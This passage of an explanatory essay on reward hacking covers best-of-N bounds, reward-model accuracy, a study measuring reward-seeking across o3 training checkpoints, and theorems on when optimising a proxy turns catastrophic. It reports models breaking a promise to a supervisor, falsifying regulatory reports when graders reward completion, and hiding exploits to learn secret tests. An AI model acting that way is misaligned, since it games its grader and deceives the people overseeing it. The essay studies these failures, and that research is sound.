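Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses carries the same risk. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound on the loss from this method that grows with the reward model's largest error, so a low average error isn't enough to keep the bound small. In the original five-answer example, taking the best of 8 answers raises true reward to 0.76, but taking the best of 100 lowers it to −0.27 because a sample that large usually includes E.

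Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that accuracy doesn't determine how fast true reward rises either. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the starting model's responses, it can raise true reward more slowly than a much less accurate one, even if it ranks every pair correctly. Both results show what can happen, without an estimate of how often it does.

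### Models that follow the grader

In these examples the reward's errors stay the same while the model moves towards them. Training may also change how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence reward-seeking. It is hard to observe, because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

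Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leaders by changing a model's beliefs about both. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

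The method was applied to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
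|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The team also tested whose preferences four checkpoints followed on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints were more likely to follow the grader's preference over those of users, company leaders or a fictional European law. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

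Responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against company leaders, changed comparatively little between earlier and later checkpoints. If later checkpoints had simply remembered the documents better, those responses should have grown stronger too. On models with known loyalties, the method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, although it did less well with the one trained to please users. In an open model that others had trained to exploit flawed tests, the preference for the grader's side on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

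The experiment does not measure gradient alignment, and its documents present a sharper conflict between the grader and the developer than ordinary training does. But it gives another reason to distrust an old estimate. The o3 results suggest that the alignment gap, which is a constant in Wang and Huang's model, can widen during training. The advantage correlation may not reveal this change, because an earlier and a later checkpoint could respond equally well to prompts where the grader is right, while the later one does more harm where the grader is wrong.

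### The dispute over catastrophe

Researchers disagree about whether optimising an imperfect proxy becomes catastrophic as models grow more capable. Optimists argue that a proxy with positive alignment is useful as long as developers limit the optimisation and keep collecting feedback. Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues support limiting optimisation, since the best penalties produced policies that beat the starting policy on true reward.

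The five-answer example shows how new feedback can help. After training at a strength of 1, a sample of 16 answers would include E 94 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent at the start. If an expert then corrected E's score to −1, training at a strength of 2 would bring true reward to 0.88 instead of −0.35. Ye and Benton saw their correlations decline during training and also kept collecting expert judgments.

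*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers some theoretical support. Its method collects feedback comparing the behaviour that the current proxy favours with that of a reference policy, then uses it to correct the proxy. Its total loss over time has the same guaranteed bound, up to a constant factor, as an earlier method for learning from comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the two behaviours differ enough for the comparison to be informative.

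On the pessimistic view, a more capable agent will reach outcomes where nobody has measured the proxy's alignment and where even slight errors can ruin the result. Medical research can illustrate the three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). Suppose an agent needs an average of 98 months of preparation before it can run a clinical trial. The trial takes a month and gives a reward of −1, and the cure that follows gives a reward of 100 in the next month. An agent that keeps producing cures receives an average reward of 0.99 a month.

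Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points for a month of trials. Producing cures earns 1.05 proxy points a month, whereas running trials forever earns 5. The agent therefore never finishes a cure, and its true reward is −1 a month, the lowest possible. Yet for an agent that does produce cures, the correlation between monthly proxy and true rewards is 0.998.

This error could easily arise when a reward model learns from human choices. People choose a trial because it may lead to a cure, but a standard reward-learning method can treat the choice as evidence that trials are valuable in themselves. The example also requires that the valuable state be hard to revisit, and that the agent be able to stay indefinitely in a state that is undesirable in itself but usually leads to the valuable one. Marklund and colleagues expect many real environments to meet these conditions, but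 their theorem covers only their example.

Limiting optimisation would prevent the failure here. By Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, running trials forever raises the proxy by 0.40 standard deviations but incurs a penalty of 0.60 for changing behaviour so much. However, this calculation starts from an agent that already produces cures. A developer who wants an agent to do something new has no such starting policy, and a strong penalty could also stop the agent from discovering a cure.

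Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general argument about objectives that reward outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set no higher than what an agent would achieve by acting without any knowledge of its environment. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, because causing great harm takes skill. They prove that an agent which fully optimises a fixed proxy can stay above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

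$$\frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}(v \,\|\, u)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $v$ is the threshold and $u$ is slightly more than the value of optimising an arbitrary goal. The KL divergence compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $u$. The remaining term, $p$, is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. If $p$ is tiny, the proxy has to rank a great many outcomes correctly, because most of the good ones will turn out to be unattainable.

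With $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A human comparison of two responses supplies at most one bit, so comparisons alone would hardly be enough. The text that language models learn from is much larger, although only some of it concerns what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that far more could be needed, because specifying a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

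The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help you infer the value of any other. In practice, someone who knows that one blackout is bad can infer that a similar one is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement remains just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. I think this is the weakest step in the argument.

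A power grid can keep running in many ways, and one of them is usually attainable even though each exact course of events is very unlikely. For a group of outcomes this broad, $p$ is close to 1, so the bound requires very little information.

The same paper also supports part of the optimistic view. It proves that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some positive strength of optimisation do better than acting without knowledge. The proof doesn't give a way to find that strength. In the five-answer example, any positive strength below about 0.9 works, but a developer who had never sampled E would have no reason to stop at that point.

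The evidence does not settle the dispute. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix a failure once they identify it. But capable models find unusual ways to score well. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the evaluation organisation METR, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests.

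In gradual training, a harmful response will often become common enough to notice before it does irreversible damage, as E does when its share passes through 5 and 16 percent. Even if E starts at one in a million, it makes up about 1 percent of answers at a strength of 4, before it takes over. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives no such warning, because it goes straight to whatever the proxy ranks highest. Developers train current models gradually and then usually deploy them with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would act as if it were maximising a fixed objective.
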